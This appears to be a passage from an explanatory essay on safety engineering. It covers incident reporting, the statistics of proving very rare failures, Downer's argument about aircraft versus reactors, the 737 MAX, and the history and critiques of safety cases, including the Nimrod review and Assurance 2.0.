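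Health services copied aviation's incident reporting form and database. England and Wales launched a national system in 2003, and by the late 2010s it was receiving about two million reports a year, compared with around 100,000 for NASA's aviation reporting system. Carl Macrae, who had studied airline safety, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had learned to collect reports but not to investigate them. Many hospital managers treated a high number of reports as an achievement in itself.

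If an expert needs 15 minutes to read a report and decide what to do, 100,000 reports take 25,000 hours, or about 16 people working full time for a year. Two million would take more than 300 people. The English system had clinicians individually read the reports of death and severe harm, and relied mainly on statistics for the rest. But the most useful reports in aviation were of near misses, such as the one involving the United crew near Dulles, in which nobody was harmed.

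Statistics on voluntary reports are hard to interpret. If a hospital's reports double, the hospital may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Because hospital staff report only a small share of harmful events, a change in willingness can easily hide a change in safety. NASA has the same problem and warns users not to treat its counts as rates. It doesn't need rates, because one good report can reveal a badly worded instruction or a confusing chart.

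England also did not adopt aviation's practice of sending reports to a neutral body. A nurse's report usually went to the hospital's own managers before it reached the national database, and from 2010 the care regulator received reports of serious incidents. The nurse got no immunity for reporting. Some health services copied more of the aviation system. In 2000, the US Department of Veterans Affairs arranged for NASA to run a confidential reporting system for its hospitals, and a Danish law in force since 2004 protects health workers from punishment on the basis of their own reports.

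Immunity is harder to justify in medicine. In aviation it applies to mistakes that did not cause an accident, and the public loses little by letting a pilot off a fine. Many medical reports concern a patient who has already been hurt, and who may want to know what happened, receive compensation or see someone disciplined. A health service could limit immunity to near misses, as aviation does, but it would then have to persuade staff that reporting harm is still safe, or find out about it another way.

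### What the cockpit had that the operating theatre lacked

Aviation's practices developed around standard tasks. Two airliners of the same model have the same switches in the same places, so a checklist can name each switch and its correct position. Patients differ far more, and one 19-item surgical checklist has to cover both a hip replacement and an operation on a brain tumour. Inserting a central line is closer to a pilot's work because it has a few steps in a fixed order and one main outcome to count. That may be why Michigan's central-line programme had some of the best results of any programme borrowed from aviation.

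Airline pilots also normally stay together from take-off to landing, whereas a nurse or anaesthetist may go off shift halfway through an operation. Pilots have often never met before the day of the flight, so crew resource management (CRM) does not depend on long acquaintance, but they have all practised the same phrases in the same kind of simulator. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses train separately, and many never rehearse together.

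Aviation's safety practices could rely on self-preservation as well as conscience, because pilots share the danger with their passengers. A co-pilot who warns the captain about low fuel is protecting both of their lives. Most surgeons care deeply about their patients, but a surgeon who ignores a nurse's warning is not in physical danger. Pilots also have a personal reason to report hazards, since a pilot who tells NASA about a confusing runway sign may have to land there again the next week. Hospitals cannot make their staff share the patients' danger, but they can make bad results matter more to a team by showing its members their own infection rates, as hospitals in Michigan did.

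It is easier to give people the authority to stop the work. At many airlines, either pilot can call off a landing, and the other is expected to comply before discussing it. The crew then climbs away and tries again a few minutes later. Two of the three pauses in the WHO checklist come before the first cut, when a team can still stop without much harm, but the checklist does not specify who may insist on stopping. Michigan's nurses had that authority over central lines, except in emergencies, when a delay could kill the patient.

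## Showing that catastrophic failure is very rare

Hospitals can count deaths to see whether a checklist helped, but aircraft designers have to convince the regulator that a new control system is safe before it carries passengers. The regulator usually requires that a failure capable of destroying the aircraft happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

The figure comes from a target for the whole aircraft, whose systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. Engineers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could be fatal, so each may cause less than one accident in a billion flight hours, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in 10 chance of suffering a given failure, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini (1993)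 in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes the aim as a failure that nobody should expect during the combined operating lives of all aircraft of that type.

### How much testing can prove

A billion hours is more than 114,000 years, so nobody can test one system for that long. Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion 10-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running continuously, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

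The best result engineers can hope for is a test with no failures, and even that proves little. If a system fails at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance that it survives n hours is

e^(−λn)

With 95 per cent confidence, engineers can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the highest rate they cannot rule out is about

λ = 3/n

If a system runs for a thousand hours without a failure, engineers can conclude only that it fails less than about once in 333 hours. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they need three billion hours without a failure.

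Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar answer by asking what an observer should believe about a program that has run for n hours without failing. If the observer knew nothing about the program beforehand, they should give it an even chance of failing within the next n hours. Greater confidence has to come from something other than the test.

Fixing the faults found in testing isn't enough to show that failure is very rare, because engineers tend to find the frequent faults first. In one command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers then have to rebuild some of their confidence in the system.

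A good record with earlier products adds less than a manufacturer might hope. Suppose a company has used the same development method for 10 systems, and all 10 were as reliable as required. For somebody with no other information, the chance that the next one will succeed is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) = 11/12

A one in 12 chance of missing the target is far too high for a system that could destroy an airliner.

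Cheaper computers have since made much longer tests possible through simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcome this but point out that engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer was right. They also argue that the limit to what anyone can show varies between systems. A nuclear shutdown system may need only a few lines of code, and engineers can learn far more about it than about the software of an air traffic network.

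### Redundancy and common causes

Engineers arrive at very small numbers mainly through redundancy, which means including more parts than the system needs, such as the second shut-off valve in the reactor example. If each of two parts has a 0.0001 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

Engineers can therefore test each part to one failure in 10,000 and claim one in 100 million for the pair. As with the valves, the claim holds only if the parts fail independently, which those tests do not show.

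The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had 13 emergency diesel generators. If each failed to start one time in 100, independently of the others, the chance of losing all 13 would be too small to matter. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the basements that held most of them, along with the switchgear that others needed. Only one kept working, an air-cooled generator on higher ground. If a flood like that comes once in 1,000 years, the plant will lose its basement generators at least that often, however many it has. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) lists the belief that the generators would fail independently among the mistakes in the plant's safety assessments.

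Aircraft have also failed unexpectedly. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean in 1982. The crew restarted them after gliding out of the cloud. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of all four engines failing as a fault in the instruments. In 1989, an engine exploded on a United Airlines DC-10, and the fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems.

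Identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, so software engineers have tried having separate teams write their own versions and deciding the output by vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. They found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently, probably in part because several teams made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. Together, the versions would fail about once in 93 million hours if their failures were independent, but could fail as often as once in 93 hours if they were not. In another of their examples, engineers could test for 100 years without seeing a shared failure and still overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

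Aviation regulators therefore don't rely on multiplication alone. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that seems, and to make sure the aircraft survives. It counts multiple failures as one unless designers can show that they are independent. The FAA introduced numbers in 1982 to supplement engineers' judgement. Like the IEC 61508 committee, it leaves design mistakes out of the calculated failure rate and relies on careful development to catch them.

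Another solution is to require less of the software. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote their first paper, British nuclear guidance let engineers claim a failure rate no lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety software, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. Requirements have since become stricter. By 2011, the protection system of the EPR, a proposed British reactor, was allowed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than that for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

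### Downer's argument about aircraft and reactors

Airliners are about as reliable as calculated, which is surprising if tests and redundancy can't support those calculations. John Downer, who studies how regulators judge technology, wanted to explain this because people sometimes argue that engineers who can build safe airliners can also build safe reactors.

Downer starts from the difference between a test and the real world. To test whether an engine can survive a flock of birds, engineers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. Experts still argue about which birds to use, how many and how fast. These uncertainties hardly matter for products that only need to work most of the time. But if the claim is one failure in a billion hours, conditions that occur once in 100 million hours can make it false, and the people who designed the test may never have thought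 of them. Downer concludes that tests and models cannot establish such reliability.

His next premise is that airliners achieve it anyway, which anyone can check because thousands of similar aircraft have flown for decades. The check is easier for a whole aircraft than for one of its systems. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. If system failures caused one accident per 10 million hours, the fleet would have about 10 accidents, enough to estimate the rate. But if one particular system never failed in that time, the 3/n rule would only support a claim of at most one failure per 33 million hours. To support a claim closer to one failure per billion hours, engineers have to combine the records of many types of aircraft, which is valid only if the designs are alike.

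According to Downer, new aircraft are much like earlier ones, and this is how the industry really knows that they are reliable. Regulators officially work from tests and models, but in practice they look at how earlier aircraft performed and whether the design changes could make the new one less reliable. Manufacturers keep those changes small. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were expected to save a lot of fuel, but manufacturers didn't adopt them until military aircraft had used both for decades.

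The industry also learns from its accidents. After de Havilland Comets broke up in flight in the early 1950s, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of openings in the cabin, and later airliners have had rounded windows. Pressure tests had missed the problem, partly because engineers had already pumped the test cabin to a higher pressure, which happened to make its metal more resistant to fatigue.

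Service experience, stable designs and learning from accidents depend on one another. Rare faults appear only after millions of hours of service, and a lesson about a row of rivets is useful only if the next aircraft has similar rivets. An industry that replaces its products within months, as AI developers do, would find this approach hard to copy.

The last premise is that reactors lack these advantages. About 400 were operating in 2011. If all of them had run since the 1950s without an accident, they would have had about 23,000 reactor-years of experience, enough to support a claim of one meltdown in 7,600 reactor-years. But the French manufacturer Areva told a British regulator to expect core damage in an EPR once in 1.6 million years (Downer and Ramana, 2020, *Empires built on sand*). Reactor designs also vary much more than airliner designs, and builders adapt each plant to local earthquake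 and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were from others. Downer replies that anyone who dismisses accidents at other designs for this reason can't count those designs' accident-free years as evidence of safety.

Downer concludes that nobody knows how reliable reactors are, and that they are probably less reliable than their makers calculate. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends these doubts to other technologies, such as deep-sea drilling. In Cartwright and Hardie's terms, long service, stable designs and accident investigation are support factors for the aviation industry's claims, but a nuclear regulator can copy the industry's calculation without having them.

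### Concorde

Downer uses Concorde to test this explanation within aviation, because it had an unusual design but the same kind of regulator as other airliners. It cruised at more than twice their speed, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a movable nose so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. One crashed after taking off from Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. From this record, Downer calculates that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

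Before its only fatal crash, Concorde had made about 50,000 flights without a fatal accident, but under the 3/n rule that record supported only a claim of no more than one fatal crash in about 17,000 flights. With the crash included, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. If conventional airliners crashed once in a million flights and Concorde was equally safe, it would have had a 5 per cent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights. The crash is therefore a reason to suspect that Concorde was more dangerous, but a single crash is too little evidence to show by how much.

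The cause of the crash doesn't fit Downer's account perfectly either. A strip of metal on the runway burst a tyre, and a piece of the tyre hit the wing and ruptured a fuel tank. Engineers already knew about this danger, because burst tyres had led to punctured tanks on a Concorde leaving Washington in 1979. The changes they made weren't enough. A larger fleet might have given them more warnings, but they could also have done more about the ones they had.

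### Risk assessment for reactors and the space shuttle

Nuclear engineers can learn from experience without waiting for meltdowns. Downer accepts that they learn some lessons, such as not to put every backup generator underground, but he may underestimate how much they learn. Reactors of different designs use similar pumps and valves, and operators can count how often these fail across hundreds of plants. Engineers can also study near misses. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) describes a night in 1985 when a feedwater pump stopped at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and 12 pieces of equipment malfunctioned within 20 minutes, but the plant recovered without a meltdown.

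But someone has to pass the lessons on. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and confused the operators. The warning did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar valve stuck open in 1979 and part of the core melted.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which some researchers have since proposed for AI, combines such data into an estimate for the whole plant. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, then follow each one through the safeguards that would have to fail. Suppose a small leak happens once in 100 years, the emergency pump fails one time in 100, and the operators fail to start a backup one time in 10. Small leaks then cause a meltdown once in

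100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 years

Suppose also that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and leaves no time to start the backup. Large breaks then cause a meltdown once in

10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 years

Small leaks are ten times as dangerous as large breaks, so the plant should train its operators before it strengthens its pipes. If the pump fails one time in 10, meltdowns will be ten times as frequent as the analysts calculated, but the ratio between the two accidents will be the same. The analysts can therefore rank the accidents correctly even if they get the total wrong. The ranking fails if they are wrong about only one of the two accidents, or leave out a third, such as a flood that disables the pump and the backup together.

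The first full study of this kind was WASH-1400, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led for US nuclear regulators. In 1975, his team estimated that a reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 years of operation. An estimate that Downer cites puts the actual rate of serious meltdowns at about one in 3,000 years of operation. In 1978, a review panel found that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary. But the team had also found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island, a few months after the review, began with a small leak that the operators misunderstood.

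Downer objects that regulators used WASH-1400's total to dismiss major accidents as too unlikely to consider. US evacuation plans covered small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the regulator's fallout models reached only 50 miles. He suggests that regulators go back to studying the consequences of a meltdown as well as its probability. They could do this and still use risk assessment to find weak points.

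NASA misjudged the risk of the space shuttle without any such calculation. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

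After Challenger, NASA adopted probabilistic risk assessment, and a 1995 study estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 145 per flight. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Two losses are too few to test the 1995 estimate closely, but they are enough to reject the managers' figure.

Risk assessment also found weak points in the shuttle. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that about 15 per cent of its heat-resistant tiles accounted for 85 per cent of the risk from tile damage. They listed insulation falling from the fuel tank as one cause of damage. In 2003, insulating foam from the tank broke a panel on the edge of Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry. The panel was part of the heat shield, but their study had not covered that part.

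NASA did not always remove the dangers it knew about. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) presents the sociologist Diane Vaughan's view that decisions by politicians and by NASA's engineers and managers combined to cause the Challenger and Columbia disasters. An analyst can estimate how often a valve will stick but would struggle to quantify schedule pressure.

### The 737 MAX

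If airliners are reliable because each new one closely resembles the last, somebody has to decide how close is close enough. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and regulators have the same difficulty with whole aircraft. Downer points out in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can examine a new design more closely than a "light modification" of an old one, but cannot define the difference exactly.

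The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. Airlines wanted an aircraft that 737 pilots could fly without extra simulator training, so Boeing had a commercial reason to present the MAX as similar to earlier 737s. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

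MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic should have prevented this, but Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. During development, Boeing had also made MCAS's largest single command about four times as strong, and some FAA specialists did not know.

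The 737's fifty years in service were good evidence about the parts that had not changed, but no evidence about MCAS, which had carried passengers for only 17 months before the first crash. This fits Downer's account, in which experience counts only as far as the design stays the same. But he also attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, unlike accidents that no test could have foreseen. A second sensor would probably have prevented them. The MAX's status as a derivative still mattered, because it led regulators to look less closely at changes where they might have found the mistakes.

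In 2020, Congress instructed the FAA to get clearer documentation from manufacturers about how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond. The FAA put this into its guidance in 2024.

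## Safety cases before AI

The FAA certifies an airliner largely by checking that its manufacturer has met a long list of detailed requirements. British law instead requires the operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms to write their own argument that the installation is safe enough, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. The argument and its evidence are called a safety case.

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

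### The parts of a safety case

Engineers often divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, as Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra do in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the argument explains why the evidence supports it. Each claim also has a context, the setting in which it is meant to hold. The table shows a small piece of a safety case for an infusion pump that gives morphine.

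| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Context | Trained nurses use the pump for adults on a hospital ward |
| Claim | The risk of the pump giving a dangerous overdose is acceptably low |
| Argument | An overdose can happen only if a nurse enters the wrong dose, the software runs the motor too fast, or the drug flows freely under gravity, and the pump makes each of these unlikely enough |
| Evidence | Trials with nurses, software tests, measurements of the valve that stops free flow, and a hazard analysis |

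The argument depends heavily on the word "only", because if the pump can give an overdose in a fourth way, good evidence about the other three doesn't support the claim. The manufacturer relies on its hazard analysis to rule this out, but a hazard analysis can miss a lot, as the two English hospital teams' analyses did. The manufacturer also needs a new case if parents use the same pump at home for a child, because the dangerous dose is smaller and the users have no training.

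A compliance checklist shows that a hospital pump meets the requirements in a standard. If the standard requires the alarm to reach a certain loudness, the manufacturer measures the alarm and ticks the box. In a safety case, the manufacturer also has to give reasons to believe that a nurse on a noisy ward will hear the alarm and reach the patient in time.

A risk assessment estimates how likely an overdose is and how much harm it would do. Guidance from the Ministry of Defence places such an assessment at the core of a safety case. The rest of the case has to show that the assessment covered the right hazards, that its estimates are believable, and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

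### From reactors to hospital software

Safety cases began in British nuclear power. A reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire in 1957, and Parliament responded with a 1959 licensing law, revised in 1965, that required operators to produce a safety case. In the 1980s, a public inquiry into building an American type of reactor in Britain relied largely on the reactor's safety case and took almost two years.

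The offshore oil industry followed other industries in adopting safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on this North Sea platform removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion, recommended in 1990 that operators write a safety case for every offshore installation. He wanted operators to do this mainly to assure themselves that their platforms were safe, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. A case that covered only equipment could have missed the cause of the explosion, so operators also had to show that they managed safety adequately, including how one shift told the next about unfinished work. Barrell (1992),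 who ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), described the new regulations while HSE was still preparing them. He noted that industry and government often look for gaps in existing controls only after a major accident.

Railways had their own disasters, a fire at King's Cross underground station in 1987 and a collision at Clapham in 1988. But the safety case regulations of 1994 were also meant to ensure that safety arrangements were compatible as the government split the national railway into private companies. The company that controlled the track therefore reviewed the safety cases of the companies that ran the trains.

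The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment in 1996, and extended the requirement to military aircraft already in service in 2002.

Medicine adopted the idea later and on a smaller scale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than 56,000 reports of harm or other problems with infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009. It then asked manufacturers for an "assurance case", a more general name for the same kind of argument. The FDA had no experience with such cases, so it limited the request to infusion pumps. In England, a 2004 report found that the health service's huge computer programme had no formal way of managing safety. Officials borrowed from IEC 61508 and the defence standard, and since 2013 makers of health software have had to submit clinical safety cases. *Changing the patient safety mindset* (Sujan and Habli, 2023) describes this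 as a narrow technical field with limited support from health organisations.

### What a safety case depends on

Requiring a safety case assumes that the operator or developer knows the system best. *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) points out that developers know more about their products than regulators do, which is a good reason to have them write the argument. It also makes it easier for them to leave something out. The regulator therefore needs enough skilled staff to find the gaps, and the power to refuse permission. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, argued in 2011 that the US petrochemical industry should not adopt the British system because the US regulator lacked the resources to run it.

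The two sides also need an agreed measure of "safe enough". British operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means they must reduce a risk unless the money, time and effort required would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule goes back to a 1949 court case about the death of a coal worker.

Suppose an oil platform has 100 workers, and an explosion that would kill them all is likely once in 10,000 years. A new valve would halve that risk for the platform's remaining 20 years. The expected number of deaths it prevents is

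100 × (1/10,000) × ½ × 20 = 0.1

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, a valve with a one-in-ten chance of preventing one is worth £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the valve if it cost £300,000. The British rule would probably require it, because the cost is more than the benefit but not grossly more.

The answer depends on the operator's estimate of the risk. If the operator expects an explosion only once in 100,000 years, the benefit falls to £20,000 and the same valve looks far too expensive. The regulator therefore has to be able to challenge the estimate in order to enforce the rule.

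In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add supporting conditions that engineers could usually take for granted: clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing. They raise these because AI developers now write safety cases too.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe at about 400 °C, in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system.

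RAF Nimrod XV230 had a safety case. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the aircraft's loss, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In its summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

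Three organisations had a chance to catch the fatal hazard, H73. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained unfinished. The Ministry of Defence's project team didn't read the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports. In November 2004, a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod, but this warning did not prevent the fatal accident.

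Work on the aircraft's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the safety case existed.

Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This belief made writing the safety case seem like paperwork. It also undermined the independent checks by exposing them to a common-cause failure, in which people in all three organisations could be careless for the same reason.

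Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence than it seemed. By the 3/n rule, even 300,000 flying hours without such a fire would support only a claimed rate of at most one per 100,000 hours. The first Nimrod entered service in 1969, but the aircraft had no permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling until about 1989, so about 20 of those years provided no evidence about that equipment. The RAF also used the aircraft more heavily from the late 1990s, so the Nimrod's reputation for safety came partly from an earlier design and lighter use.

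Similar problems appeared in other safety cases, so they are hard to blame only on the incompetence of the people who worked on Nimrod. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen faults found across military safety cases. For example, consultants who had never seen the equipment wrote long documents about it, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The paper also quotes similar complaints from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, published in 2001, before most of the work on the Nimrod case. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

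Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. His main recommendations were:

- Call them "risk cases", so that nobody starts by assuming safety.
- Write them in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.
- Keep one short case for each type of aircraft, and update it throughout the aircraft's life.
- Make the effort proportionate to the risk.

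The new name didn't last. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3* still uses the term "safety case", but it has a chapter on the mistakes made with the Nimrod. The lesson also reached the nuclear industry, where safety cases began. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors covers the Nimrod's shortcomings in an appendix.

### Evidence from six industries

Sujan and colleagues asked whether hospitals should write safety cases. They drew on a study in which experts reviewed practice in six industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. The experts checked each other's work, but they wrote their summaries of the literature quickly, in early 2011, and may have missed some evidence.

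Research has found that industries adopted safety cases because it seems sensible to write down the reasons for believing that something is safe, not because anyone had shown that doing so reduces accidents. An evaluation of the British rules for major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that they had lowered the risk. Railways became steadily safer after 1994, but they had been improving before then. Regulators do not require safety cases for certifying airliners, which have one of the best safety records of all. However, a study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand found that the industry still regarded safety cases as the most effective approach, though this is an opinion rather than a result based on accident counts.

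The criteria for accepting a safety case were often vague. Some people in the car industry treated the safety case as a place to store documents, while others saw it as an argument for why the documents justified confidence.

Hospitals lack several of the conditions that support safety cases. They have no agreed level of acceptable risk, so each team decides which risks to reduce and by how much. Several regulators oversee them in different ways, often by looking at past harm, and few inspectors have experience judging a safety argument. Sujan and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to first use safety cases to describe their risks, without trying to prove that those risks are acceptable. Researchers had already tried this for the handover from day to night staff.

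This would be a more modest practice than the one in nuclear power. A hospital that honestly lists its dangers gives a regulator reasons to punish it. Sujan and colleagues say that hospitals would need assurance against such punishment, much as pilots needed protection before they would report their mistakes to NASA.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objects to starting from the claim that a system is safe. People who set out to show this tend to notice evidence that supports them and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why the system is safe. A hazard analyst tries to find out how it could be unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* describes her related complaint that companies assemble the case after the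 fact. By then, changing the design is expensive, and the people writing the case have a reason to explain problems away.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this bias can mislead. Suppose an assessor thinks an infusion pump is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe pump passes a certain test 99 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one passes 90 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the pump is safe is

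0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52 per cent

Ten easy tests, if independent, would raise the probability that the pump is safe to only 72 per cent. A single test that unsafe pumps pass 10 per cent of the time would raise it to 91 per cent. A manufacturer looking for evidence that its pump is safe can fill a report with easy tests, and that report will look more impressive than one containing only the hard test.

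Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agrees that confirmation bias is a danger, and says that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for that reason. He thinks she pays too little attention to the regulator and too much to the Nimrod aircraft. Her paper contrasts safety cases with the stricter rules for American nuclear submarines, but one organisation runs those submarines and they come in only a few designs. Oil platforms vary so much that a single set of detailed rules would not suit them all.

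Wilkinson also disputes her statement that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had "much higher accident rates". She gave no source for it, and he says the North Sea figures don't support it. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the new system began, so they can't show whether it made platforms safer. His best evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards, and for some companies this was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. However, the review was about perceived benefits, and Wilkinson had helped develop the offshore system.

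Others doubt that safety cases cause more bias than other methods. A contributor to the SystemSafety mailing list's *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* discussion knew companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment to aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached the two. This is one person's impression, but it points to a weakness in Leveson's argument, since a manufacturer filling in a compliance checklist also wants to pass.

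Independent review can reduce the bias, but Leveson (2014) argued in a mailing-list exchange headed *NYTimes* that it would not help where the methods of analysis were inadequate. Her main worry was that regulators were setting goals without any engineering technique for checking whether a company had met them. This problem is greatest for software, because no reviewer can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours when nobody can measure it.

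### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who have developed a stricter kind of safety case called Assurance 2.0, share much of Leveson's concern. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) names complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. This criticism also comes from inside the field, since Bloomfield was among the first people to propose structured safety cases.

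Authors may build an argument from only five kinds of step, which makes it easier to check:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by stating how much morphine counts as an overdose.
- Substitution replaces one claim with another that supports it, such as a claim about the prototype in place of one about the pump on sale.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as the three ways an overdose can happen.
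- Calculation works out one value from others.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result or other evidence.

Each time an author breaks a claim into smaller ones, the smaller claims together must normally guarantee the larger one. An author who divides overdoses into three types must add and defend a separate claim that there is no fourth. In an ordinary safety case, a statement that there are only three types might go unquestioned.

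Even a logically perfect argument can leave a lot of doubt. If it needs ten independent claims to be true, and the author is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ = 60 per cent

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby require good logic but also consider probability, organised challenge and the risks that remain. They say the finished argument must be strong enough that its reviewers can't think of any new information that would change their minds.

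Evidence can agree with a claim without supporting it, so reviewers ask how much it should raise their confidence, and whether they would expect to see the same evidence if the claim were false, as with the easy tests of the pump. They also separate measurements from the conclusions the author draws from them. For example, "The pump rejected every dangerous dose in our trial" is a measurement, and the author must justify using it to conclude that the pump will reject dangerous doses on the ward.

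Anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument. For example, a reviewer might object that the trial used only experienced nurses. The manufacturer must answer with further argument or evidence, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk. The exchange stays in the case, so later reviewers can see who raised the problem and how the manufacturer dealt with it. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the pump is unsafe.

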